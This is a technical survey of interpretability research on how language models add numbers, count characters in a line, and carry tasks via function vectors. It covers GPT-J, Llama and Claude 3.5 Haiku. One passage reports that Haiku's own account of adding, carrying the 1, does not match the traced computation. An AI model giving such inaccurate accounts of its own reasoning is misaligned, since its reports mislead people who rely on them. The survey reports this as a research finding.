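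Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, instead treat Fourier features as the basis of an algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They propose that the residual stream at a number $a$ has the form

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\; \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \ldots,\; \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

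with periods $T = 2, 5, 10, 100$. The matrix $C$, which they fitted to the model, converts these nine values into a vector of the right size. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, which rises steadily as it goes round. Here four circles share one rising line.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found three of the periods through a Fourier analysis of GPT-J's vectors for the numbers up to 360. The peak at period 2 disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360, though later experiments supported that period. They added a period of 100 partly because the signal there was large and partly because people count in tens.

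To find out whether the model uses the helix, they patched it in. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the vector at that number with some version of the right one, and measured how much the right answer's logit increased. The table shows the largest average increase at any layer:

| Replacement vector | Increase in logit |
|---|---|
| The model's own vector | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
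| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The principal components are the nine directions along which the vectors vary most, so they are a strong baseline. The helix outperformed them even though a formula fixes all nine of its values in advance. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not have this effect, and removing the helix from the residual stream did about as much damage as removing the whole vector. These results are strong causal evidence that GPT-J uses these features when it adds.

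The helix doesn't fully describe how GPT-J stores numbers. It did worse than the principal components on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$. GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers differently, since the main direction of variation has a sharp break at 100. The formula has therefore not been shown to cover sums such as 226 + 68.

For 26 + 68, the clock algorithm turns each number into a fraction of a full turn on every circle and adds the turns:

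| Period | 26 | 68 | Total | Position of 94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 8/10 | 14/10 | 4/10 |
| 100 | 26/100 | 68/100 | 94/100 | 94/100 |

On the circle with period 10, 14/10 of a turn ends at the same place as 4/10. That is enough for a small network that does modular addition, but ordinary addition also has to distinguish 94 from 194, which have the same position on every circle. The line distinguishes them, because 26 and 68 add up to 94 on it.

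Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds two numbers, $a$ and $b$, in stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits. At some layers, the nine-value helix for the sum described the last token's vector better than 27 principal components did. About 1% of the neurons were enough for GPT-J to get 80% of the prompts right. Replacing the inputs to those neurons with fitted waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ preserved roughly three quarters of their performance.

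Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers carry out the middle stage using the angle-addition identities, but they could not isolate that computation. They found helices for the two input numbers and for the output sum. However, if GPT-J stores numbers as helices, the answer 94 could have that form whichever method produced it. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that GPT-J represents numbers as helices than that it adds them with the clock algorithm. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B, where Kantamneni and Tegmark think other algorithms are probably involved.

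The circles help to explain GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. If each circle contributes a cosine, as in the modular algorithm, the right answer scores 4. An answer off by 10 has the same position as the right answer on three of the circles and scores 0.81 on the fourth, for a total of 3.81. An answer off by 1 scores only 1.12. These scores assume equal weights, which the real model doesn't have, but GPT-J's logits do rise and fall with a period of 10. They also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why errors of −10 are more common than errors of +10.

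Kantamneni and Tegmark also considered whether a failure to carry could explain the errors. If it did, answers that were 10 too low should have been especially common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, but they were not.

### Whether the two explanations conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from describing the same neurons at different levels. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave in $a+b$ with period 5, which peaks when the sum leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. If only the peaks are high enough to activate the neuron, it responds to sums such as 84, 89 and 94. Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that it reads from the helix, while Nikankin and colleagues would class it as a modulo heuristic. A wave with period 10 can likewise produce a rule about the last digit. One neuron that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B promotes numbers including 164, 364 and 464, roughly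 as a wave with period 100 would.

Other heuristics don't fit the helix. For example, another Llama neuron is active when a difference is divisible by 8. Any combination of waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 repeats every 100, but divisibility by 8 doesn't, since 8 is divisible by 8 and 108 isn't. The neuron's activation must therefore depend partly on something besides these four circles.

The two accounts conflict over whether the neurons work in a particular order. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of separate, memorised rules. In the clock account, one set of layers builds a representation of the sum and a later set reads it. Stolfo and colleagues provide independent support for two stages in GPT-J. MLP layers 14 to 18 had the largest effects when they patched between questions with the same answer, and layers 19 and 20 did when the answers differed. Kantamneni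 and Tegmark also put the boundary between layers 18 and 19.

Neither group explains how the model combines information about two numbers into information about their sum. A neuron that responds only to sums between 80 and 110 must receive an input that already depends on both numbers in a way that distinguishes those sums from others. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that respond to single numbers and could provide the information needed, but they didn't trace how later neurons combine it. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this step either. If the model performed it by multiplying waves, it would have an algorithm whose result the heuristics only read out. "Bag of heuristics" would be the better description if the step consisted of many separately learned associations, even with numbers stored on a helix.

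The two groups also tested rather different abilities. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 and bare prompts, and GPT-J got only 23% of the additions right. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers up to 99 and told the model to output only a number, and GPT-J got 80.5% right. Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama in the most detail, while Kantamneni and Tegmark did so with GPT-J, so each explanation may be more accurate for the model its proponents studied most.

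### The same problem in symbols, words and code

Both explanations would be less interesting if they applied only to prompts like "26 + 68 =". Stolfo and colleagues made an early check by writing the numbers as words. In layer 19 of GPT-J, half of the 400 most important neurons for sums written in digits were also among the top 400 for sums written in words. The overlap between sums and retrieving a number from the prompt was 22–23%, while the overlap between sums and factual questions was about 10%, no more than expected by chance.

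Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this much more thoroughly in three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote the same problems as symbols, Python code and word problems, ranked the neurons separately for each format, and selected those that ranked highly in all three. For addition and subtraction, keeping only these shared neurons in the later MLP layers nearly restored the full faithfulness score, while removing them sharply reduced it. They left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so these results concern only the last part of the computation.

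Performance depends on the format. Llama 3 8B solved 96.9% of multiplication problems written as code, 75.4% of those written in symbols and 65.3% of the word problems. Naganna and colleagues took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activity of shared neurons from the top 50 or so in each layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats share a circuit, which is sometimes in the wrong state.

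This seems plausible, but the experiment doesn't quite establish it. In the successful run, the later neurons at the last token already carry the right answer, so copying their activations may just deliver that answer to the output. The original failure could have happened at any earlier step, such as selecting which numbers in the word problem to add.

The shared neurons' roles also varied more across formats than the set of neurons did. In Llama 3 8B, 53.9% of the shared addition neurons that fitted a heuristic had exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats, compared with about 5% by chance. For the other operations, the figure was 20–25%. Partial agreement was much more common, since one neuron can have several types. Nearly four fifths of the labels for addition in symbols concerned the answer rather than the numbers in the prompt. The answer is the same in every format,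 so it isn't very surprising that many of these neurons work across formats.

Earlier stages seem to depend more on the wording. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found a small set of attention connections that brings the numbers to the last token. According to Naganna and colleagues, this set works for simple prompts but fails on word problems and code. They also cite *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which reports that models first form an abstract representation of the operation and then carry it out.

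How a model splits numbers into tokens may matter more than the wording. The models in the two main studies represent each number in the tested range as one token, but Gemma 2 9B uses a separate token for each digit, so it must also combine the digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions might not hold for such models, because the methods people learn at school depend on separate digits. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modular Arithmetic* that language models do solve arithmetic digit by digit.

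This third description may be closer to the helix than it sounds because, as Kantamneni and Tegmark point out, decimal digits amount to a helix with periods 10, 100 and so on. The two differ in how they handle carrying. A method that adds the digits of 26 and 68 separately has to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, while a rotation on the circle with period 100 already includes the carry. A model that adds digit by digit should therefore make more errors of exactly 10 on sums that need a carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for this pattern in GPT-J and did not find it.

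## Two-digit addition and character counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The studies of GPT-J and Llama left one step of addition unexplained: how the models turn information about two numbers into information about their sum. Two papers that Anthropic published together in March 2025 propose a mechanism for this step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to addition and many other behaviours. A later Anthropic study started from the same method to study how Haiku tracks the length of a line of text.

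### How an attribution graph is built

A single neuron in a large model often responds to several unrelated things, so a diagram of which neurons influence which would be hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers using more interpretable units called features. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, but only about 235 are active at a typical token, because training penalised activity. Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a "replacement model".

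An attribution graph shows how the active features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on that prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. This works only because the researchers freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original run. They then prune the graph, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour, and group related features by hand.

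The transcoder reproduces the MLP layers' output with a normalised error of about 22% in Haiku. Error nodes in the graph make up the difference between that output and the transcoder's reconstruction. These nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph can't show what they represent or what produced them. Because attention is frozen, the graph also shows what a head moved between tokens but not why the head attended there. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but omits the matching step of the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues had explained in a much smaller model four years earlier.

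### 36 + 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has two main kinds of path:

- Low-precision features represent one number near 36 and another near 60. They activate a feature for sums near 92.
- Other features represent the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates features for sums ending in 5.

Later features combine the two results. Of the numbers ending in 5, the closest to 92 is 95.

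Ameisen and colleagues call the features for particular pairs of inputs "lookup table" features, and they give a neat argument for why the model needs them. A feature is active when the sum of its inputs is high enough. If $u(a)$ is the input from the first number's last digit, $v(b)$ the input from the second's and $c$ a constant, then

$$[u(6)+v(9)+c] + [u(7)+v(8)+c] = [u(6)+v(8)+c] + [u(7)+v(9)+c]$$

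Suppose a feature adds a separate contribution from each number and is active when the total is positive. If it is active for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, which end in 5, it must also be active for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, which end in 4 and 6, because the same four contributions make up both pairs. So no feature can detect "the sum ends in 5" in one step from separate information about the two numbers.

A feature for a single pair of digits avoids this problem. If $u(6)$ and $v(9)$ are 1, all other values of $u$ and $v$ are 0, and $c$ is −1.5, the feature is active only for 6 + 9. A later feature can combine the pairs that give the same last digit. Ameisen and colleagues found that the features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both connect to features for answers ending in 5. The argument should also apply to ordinary MLP neurons, unless attention heads have already combined the two numbers, so it suggests what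 the missing step in open models might look like.

The graph describes the replacement model, so its claims need testing in Haiku itself. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of a group of features and let the later layers respond:

| Features reversed | Result |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | Haiku answers 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | Haiku answers 91 |
| Lookup features for 6 + 9 | Probability spreads over a range of about 5 |
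| Sum ends in 95 | Probability spreads more widely |
| Rough size of either number | The size path weakens, but the last-digit path doesn't |

The answer 98 keeps the correct tens digit and has the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the 6 had become a 9. But by the same reasoning the second experiment should have given 92, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The evidence that the two paths are largely separate is better but still fairly coarse, since the researchers reversed whole groups of features and usually reported results for the layers where this had the largest effect. Their procedure also guarantees that some effects on other features will match the graph, which is why Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in Haiku's answer.

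Ameisen and colleagues call the result a "graph of heuristics", a version of the heuristics account in which the rules use one another's outputs. Some of the features, such as those for numbers that start with particular digits, don't fit the waves in the trigonometric account.

With addition, the researchers could also check their feature labels unusually thoroughly, by plotting each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Judging from examples of ordinary text, they had thought that a feature for 6 + 9 detected any sum ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be worse for subjects like refusal, where nobody can list every possible input.

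### Sums without a plus sign

The lookup feature for 6 + 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements whose earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, it is active where Haiku predicts that a period starting at minute 6 will end at minute 45. It is also active in a table of costs that rise by about $9,000 a row.

The best example is an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number plus 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the lookup features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence that Haiku uses the same features to date a citation and to do a sum. But Lindsey and colleagues don't report how often these features are active when there is nothing to add, and they leave open how Haiku recognises that a citation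 calls for addition.

Naganna and colleagues found a similar case of reuse in Llama 3, where symbols, code and word problems share neurons. The overlap was greatest among the 50 to 100 most important neurons in each layer and shrank as they included less important ones.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Yet the graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same features as before, including the estimate of the sum's rough size. The explanation is partly right, since Haiku does look up the last digit of 6 + 9, but the graph shows no carrying from one column to the next.

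Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. This is plausible, but they tested only one sum, and their graph has error nodes, so the transcoder may have missed a carrying step. At the least, a model's fluent explanation is poor evidence of how it reached its answer.

### Counting the characters in a line

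Lines in emails, source code and court rulings often break at a fixed width. To predict a line break, a model has to compare the space left on the line with the length of the next word, but its input doesn't include the length of each token. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the correct line breaks with high probability at every width.

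In the main example, the line width is 50 characters and the last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. That leaves eight characters, but the next word, "aluminum.", needs ten including the space before it and the full stop, so Haiku should start a new line.

Attention heads in the first two layers do most of the counting. Each head attends to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. It converts this pattern into an estimate of the character count by assuming an average token length of about four characters, then corrects for unusually long or short tokens. For example, if a head attends only to the line break for 4 tokens and can spread its attention over 8 more, full attention to the break means about 16 characters and none means about 48. Each estimate is crude, but five first-layer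 heads together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97.

The average vectors for the counts from 1 to 150 lie along a curve that winds through about six dimensions of the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues call this curve a manifold. If the count $i$ and the width $k$ were instead distances along a straight line, they would be hard to compare, because a head's attention score would be proportional to $ik$, which grows with either number and has no peak where they are close.

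On a circle, the head can do better. Suppose the current token stores $i$ as the angle $\omega i$, and the previous line break stores the width of its own line as $\omega k$. If the head's QK circuit rotates one of them by $\omega\epsilon$, the score becomes

$$\cos(\omega(k - i - \epsilon))$$

As long as the counts cover less than a full turn, this is highest when exactly $\epsilon$ characters remain. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but the principle is the same. It resembles the use of rotations in modular addition. In the residual stream, the vectors for a count and a width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the QK circuit of one of these "boundary heads" transforms them, the similarity is close to 1 where the count is slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

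Haiku uses several boundary heads with different offsets, because the output of a single head can be nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The heads' combined output distinguishes the whole range. Near the end of the model, the vectors for the space left and for the length of the next word are roughly perpendicular, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it ranks a place where the line should break above one where it shouldn't 91% of the time.

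Gurnee and colleagues tested the role of the character count by intervening on it. Removing the counting dimensions at an early layer had a large effect on Haiku's loss only where the next token was a line break. In the aluminium example, they subtracted the average vector for 42 characters and added the average for another count. Making this edit in only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. A similar experiment on the space remaining also worked.

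The researchers then used the mechanism to create a kind of optical illusion. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", a marker in files that list changes to code. When they inserted "@@" into the aluminium example without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and Haiku stopped predicting the line break. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. The few that strongly disrupted the prediction mostly came from code, and strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt it more. This is better evidence than another ablation, because the researchers used what they knew about the heads to find an error that few people would have thought to look for.

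The explanation of the line break doesn't cover how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines, or what it does when the next word has several tokens. But it explains why the boundary heads attend where they do, which an ordinary attribution graph leaves out. The graph was still important at the start. Gurnee and colleagues had tried probing and patching without it and made little progress, partly because they didn't expect Haiku to store the line width only at line breaks.

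### Where the method fails, and tests on open models

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even their graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model computes. On a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku refused.

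The replacement model may also produce the right output through a different mechanism from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues compared how the two models respond to changes in their internal values. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short steps than for long chains of steps.

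Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on Haiku because Anthropic hasn't released its weights, but some have tried the method on open models. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tests it on GPT-2 small with the "greater than" task, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already explained. Goodfire trained its own transcoder and found features that make later years more likely. But one of the most influential features promoted the same years whatever the starting year, so it would make 1762 more likely as the end of a war that began in 1790. The neurons in the original study depended much more clearly on the starting year, so the method found relevant features but didn't cleanly recover the known mechanism.

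HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) reproduces part of the counting study on open models and disputes one of Anthropic's findings. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) studies four models from different families, from Pythia 410M to Gemma 2 9B, and concludes that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks.

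## How function vectors carry a task from one prompt to another

The circuits described so far each perform one task, such as copying a name or adding two numbers. A language model that reads "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" first has to work out which task the examples demonstrate. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few attention heads carry this information to the last token. They summed the average outputs of these heads and called the result a function vector. When they added this vector to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples, the model often performed the task anyway.

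### Extracting the vector for antonyms

Todd and colleagues began with a cruder experiment. They ran GPT-J on many antonym prompts, averaged the residual stream at the last token after layer 12, and added this average while the model processed a new word without examples. GPT-J then gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The average evidently contained something about the task, mixed in with everything else the prompts had in common. To isolate it, they looked for the heads responsible:

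1. Run 100 prompts, each with ten correct pairs and a new word, and average what each head writes at the last token. The average keeps what the prompts share and loses most of what is specific to particular words.
2. Make 25 prompts in which the examples' answers are in random order, so that "hot" might go with "short" and "tall" with "cold". These examples no longer demonstrate a rule.
3. Run a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. Measure how much the probability of the right antonym rises.
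4. Repeat this for every head and for other tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average gains.
5. Add up the chosen heads' averages from the antonym prompts.

For a head $k$ and a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ whose right answer is $y$, the gain in step 3 is the causal indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{CIE}_k(\tilde p) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_k := \bar a_k^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

Here $a_k$ is the head's output and $\bar a_k^{\,t}$ is its average over the correct prompts for task $t$. Step 4 ranks the heads by the average of this effect over all tasks $T$ and their shuffled prompts $\tilde P_t$:

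$$\mathrm{AIE}_k = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \frac{1}{|\tilde P_t|} \sum_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t} \mathrm{CIE}_k(\tilde p)$$

If $A$ is the set of heads with the highest scores, the function vector for task $t$ is

$$v_t = \sum_{k \in A} \bar a_k^{\,t}$$

Todd and colleagues used the same heads for every task, and only the heads' average outputs differed between tasks. They used 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, because adding more brought little improvement on most tasks. For Llama 2 70B they used 100 of 5,120. The best single head in GPT-J raised the probability of the right answer by only about 5 percentage points on average, so the large effects come from adding the outputs of several heads together.

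"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" adds the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B). The vector is the sum of the average outputs of chosen attention heads in several layers, so adding it at one layer is a shortcut. Adding each head's average output at its own layer worked about as well.

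Using shuffled prompts affects which heads this procedure finds. A shuffled prompt about countries still lists capital cities, so it shows the model what kind of answer to give. Heads that carry the relation between country and capital should therefore have a much larger effect in step 3 than heads that carry only the kind of answer.

### Accuracy with and without the vector

Todd and colleagues concentrated on six tasks: antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, French translation, past tenses and plurals. The table shows average accuracy with ten shuffled examples in the prompt and with none.

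| Model | Vector added | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J | Average residual stream | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J | FV | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | None | 32.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | FV | 90.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | FV | 96.5% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly with ten examples. The 57.5% is therefore the share of GPT-J's few-shot successes that the vector reproduces, not its accuracy on the tasks as a whole. When Todd and colleagues included the other queries for GPT-J, the results barely changed.

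The low scores without a vector are expected because a prompt containing only the word "France" doesn't specify a task. The vector supplies the instruction, but the answer still has to come from the model.

Accuracy also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In a related experiment that gave GPT-J no examples, accuracy with the FV was 83.2% on capital cities but only 19.7% on past tenses. On 34 further tasks, average accuracy was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. The vector barely helped GPT-J with synonyms, the sentiment of film reviews or naming an athlete's sport.

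### New wording, ordinary sentences and multiple choice

To check whether the vector represents more than the format of the prompts it came from, Todd and colleagues tested it in GPT-J on 20 other templates, with different separators and labels, such as "Input" and "Output". On prompts without examples, average accuracy was 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without it. The vector therefore transfers to other templates, but the template still matters a good deal, since the standard deviation was 16.7 percentage points.

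Function vectors can also carry a task into ordinary sentences. Given a sentence about looking up "marriage" in a dictionary, GPT-J with the antonym vector gave "divorce" as the word's meaning. Across five sentences of this kind, with different words inserted, GPT-J produced the right antonym 46% to 68% of the time with the vector and less than 3% of the time without it. Accuracy varied more between sentences for other tasks, from 19% to 51% with the French vector and from 16% to 67% with the past-tense vector.

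The scoring here was more lenient than before, because the right word could appear anywhere in the next five tokens. Todd and colleagues also added the vector again at each new token. After translating one word, GPT-J sometimes continued in French. They took this as a sign that the vector captures more than word-by-word translation, but the repeated addition could also explain it.

Later work found that a function vector also depends on the format of the question. In all of the earlier tests the model has to produce the answer itself, whereas in a multiple-choice question it only has to pick a letter. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) extracted vectors for seven relations, including antonyms, from both formats in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. The two vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same format had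 an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though they included different relations.

Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". An antonym function vector taken from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts raised the probability of the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the one from multiple-choice prompts mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket, which is how the answers in those prompts began. A function vector therefore seems to combine the relation with the format, as in something like "give the antonym as a multiple-choice answer".

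The heads are more general than the vectors. When Opiełka and colleagues patched activity from one format into the other, they identified the same FV heads. They also found other heads whose outputs group prompts by relation, regardless of format. Vectors built from those heads transferred more evenly between formats. These vectors could strengthen a task that was already in the prompt, but they had almost no effect on a prompt without examples.

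*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports better transfer across wordings in six newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using eight phrasings for each of 12 tasks. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, an antonym vector gave about 74% accuracy both on the phrasing it came from and on the others. Accuracy with the Spanish translation vector dropped from 83% on its original phrasing to 66% on the others. But every phrasing named the task, as in "The opposite of X is", so the vectors only had to help the model follow an instruction already in the prompt. Nadaf also picked the best layer and strength for each vector, and extracted the vectors from the whole residual stream instead of from selected heads.

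The method does not yet work in every model. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) extends it to models that process images as well as text, but *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors have so far failed to make Gemma 3 models perform tasks without examples in the prompt.

### Whether the vector is just a list of likely words

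There is a simpler explanation for many of these results. The vector for capital cities might just raise the logits of all capital cities, and the word "France" would then favour Paris among them.

To test this, Todd and colleagues decoded each vector with the model's output step, as if it were the final residual stream. The capital-city vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and the plural vector gave words such as "cards" and "stocks". These results fit the simpler explanation. The antonym vector gave words that suggest reversal, such as "counterpart" and "negate", but few would be the right answer to a typical query. The French vector gave mostly meaningless fragments.

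They then searched for a new vector that decodes to the same probabilities for the top 100 words, and used it in place of the original. They did the same for the whole vocabulary. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy without examples:

| Task | Original FV | Rebuilt from top 100 words | Rebuilt from all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capital letters | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
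| Capital cities | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The top 100 words recover almost none of the effect for four of the tasks, but they recover most of it for capital cities, so the simpler explanation is partly right for that task. The last column is harder to interpret. GPT-J's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and its residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions, so matching every token's probability leaves little freedom in the vector's direction. A rebuilt vector that works may therefore just be a close copy of the original, so its success with antonyms and French is weak evidence that the words matter.

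Todd and colleagues also measured which words gain the most for a particular query. If the vector gave every word a fixed boost to its logit, the change in log probability of word $w$ on query $q$ would be

$$\Delta \log P(w \mid q) = b_w - c_q$$

where $b_w$ is the boost and $c_q$ is a correction that is the same for every word. The ranking of words by their gain would then be the same for every country.

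| Word | Gain for "South Africa" | Gain for "Syria" |
|---|---|---|
| London | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Moscow | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Paris | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Bangkok | 0.3 | 1.3 |

These four cities fit the formula closely, since each gains about 1 more for Syria than for South Africa. But the largest gains don't fit it. For South Africa, the token that begins "Pretoria" gained 4.7, which multiplies its probability by about 110, and for Syria, "Damascus" gained 4.9. The vector seems to give capital cities in general a modest boost, but most of the right answer's boost seems to depend on the country.

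The layer where researchers add the vector also matters. Todd and colleagues found that accuracy was highest when they added $v_t$ in early or middle layers, and collapsed about two thirds of the way through the model. In Llama 2 70B, the sharp fall came after layer 48 of 80. The vector's direct effect on the logits is roughly the same at every layer, because the same $v_t$ ends up in the final sum that produces them, but adding it later leaves fewer layers that can respond to it. The direct effect alone therefore does very little, and the vector must work mainly by changing what later layers compute. This is the strongest evidence that a function vector triggers a computation.

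It is less clear which layers do that computation. Comparing methods in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) point out that adding a vector late can't correct what earlier layers have already computed. Those layers may already have determined another output, even if the layers that could find the antonym come later.

Antonyms also show that a task can't be a fixed step from one word's vector to another's, as an older idea held. If adding $v$ took "big" to "small", adding it again would have to take "small" back to "big". Then $2v = 0$, so $v$ is zero and the two words have the same vector. The same argument applies to any task that returns to its starting word when repeated enough times. Todd and colleagues extracted a vector for "next item" that made GPT-J continue from Sunday to Monday, December to January and "z" to "a".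 Without the vector, GPT-J had usually repeated the word.

Nadaf reports that decoding fails in the newer models too. Vectors that gave more than 90% accuracy on past tenses, plurals or Spanish translation decoded to fragments such as "deo" and "aber". This fits the idea that the vectors work as instructions, but the failure of one decoding method doesn't establish what they contain.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

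If function vectors represent tasks in separable parts, it should be possible to combine them. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model might copy the first item, copy the last item, or name the capital of the first. Todd and colleagues extracted a vector for each of these tasks and computed a fourth:

$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last copy}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

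The subtraction should remove "first" and "copy", leaving "last" and "capital", so that the model answers "Paris". They did the same with other tasks in place of capitals. The table shows some of GPT-J's results, this time on all queries, including those it gets wrong even when the prompt contains examples.

| Task on the last item | Ten examples | Vector extracted from examples | Vector from the sum |
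|---|---|---|---|
| Name its capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Name the company that makes it | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Write it in capital letters | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Give its past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Give its antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Translate it into French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The sum works better than ten examples of the task for capitals, but it is nearly useless for antonyms and French. GPT-J can evidently find the capital of the last country much more often than it does when given examples, so its difficulty may lie in working out the task from the examples.

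The pattern also changes between models. In Llama 2 13B, the sum for capitals scored 0.37, compared with 0.86 for prompting with examples and 0.73 for the extracted vector. In Llama 2 70B, the sum scored 0.94, higher than both. The sum for French scored poorly in every model, reaching 0.17 in the largest. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works because choosing a word from a list and transforming it rely on different mechanisms. That could be true of some tasks, but it doesn't yet predict which sums will work or explain why one works in the 70B model and not in the 13B model.

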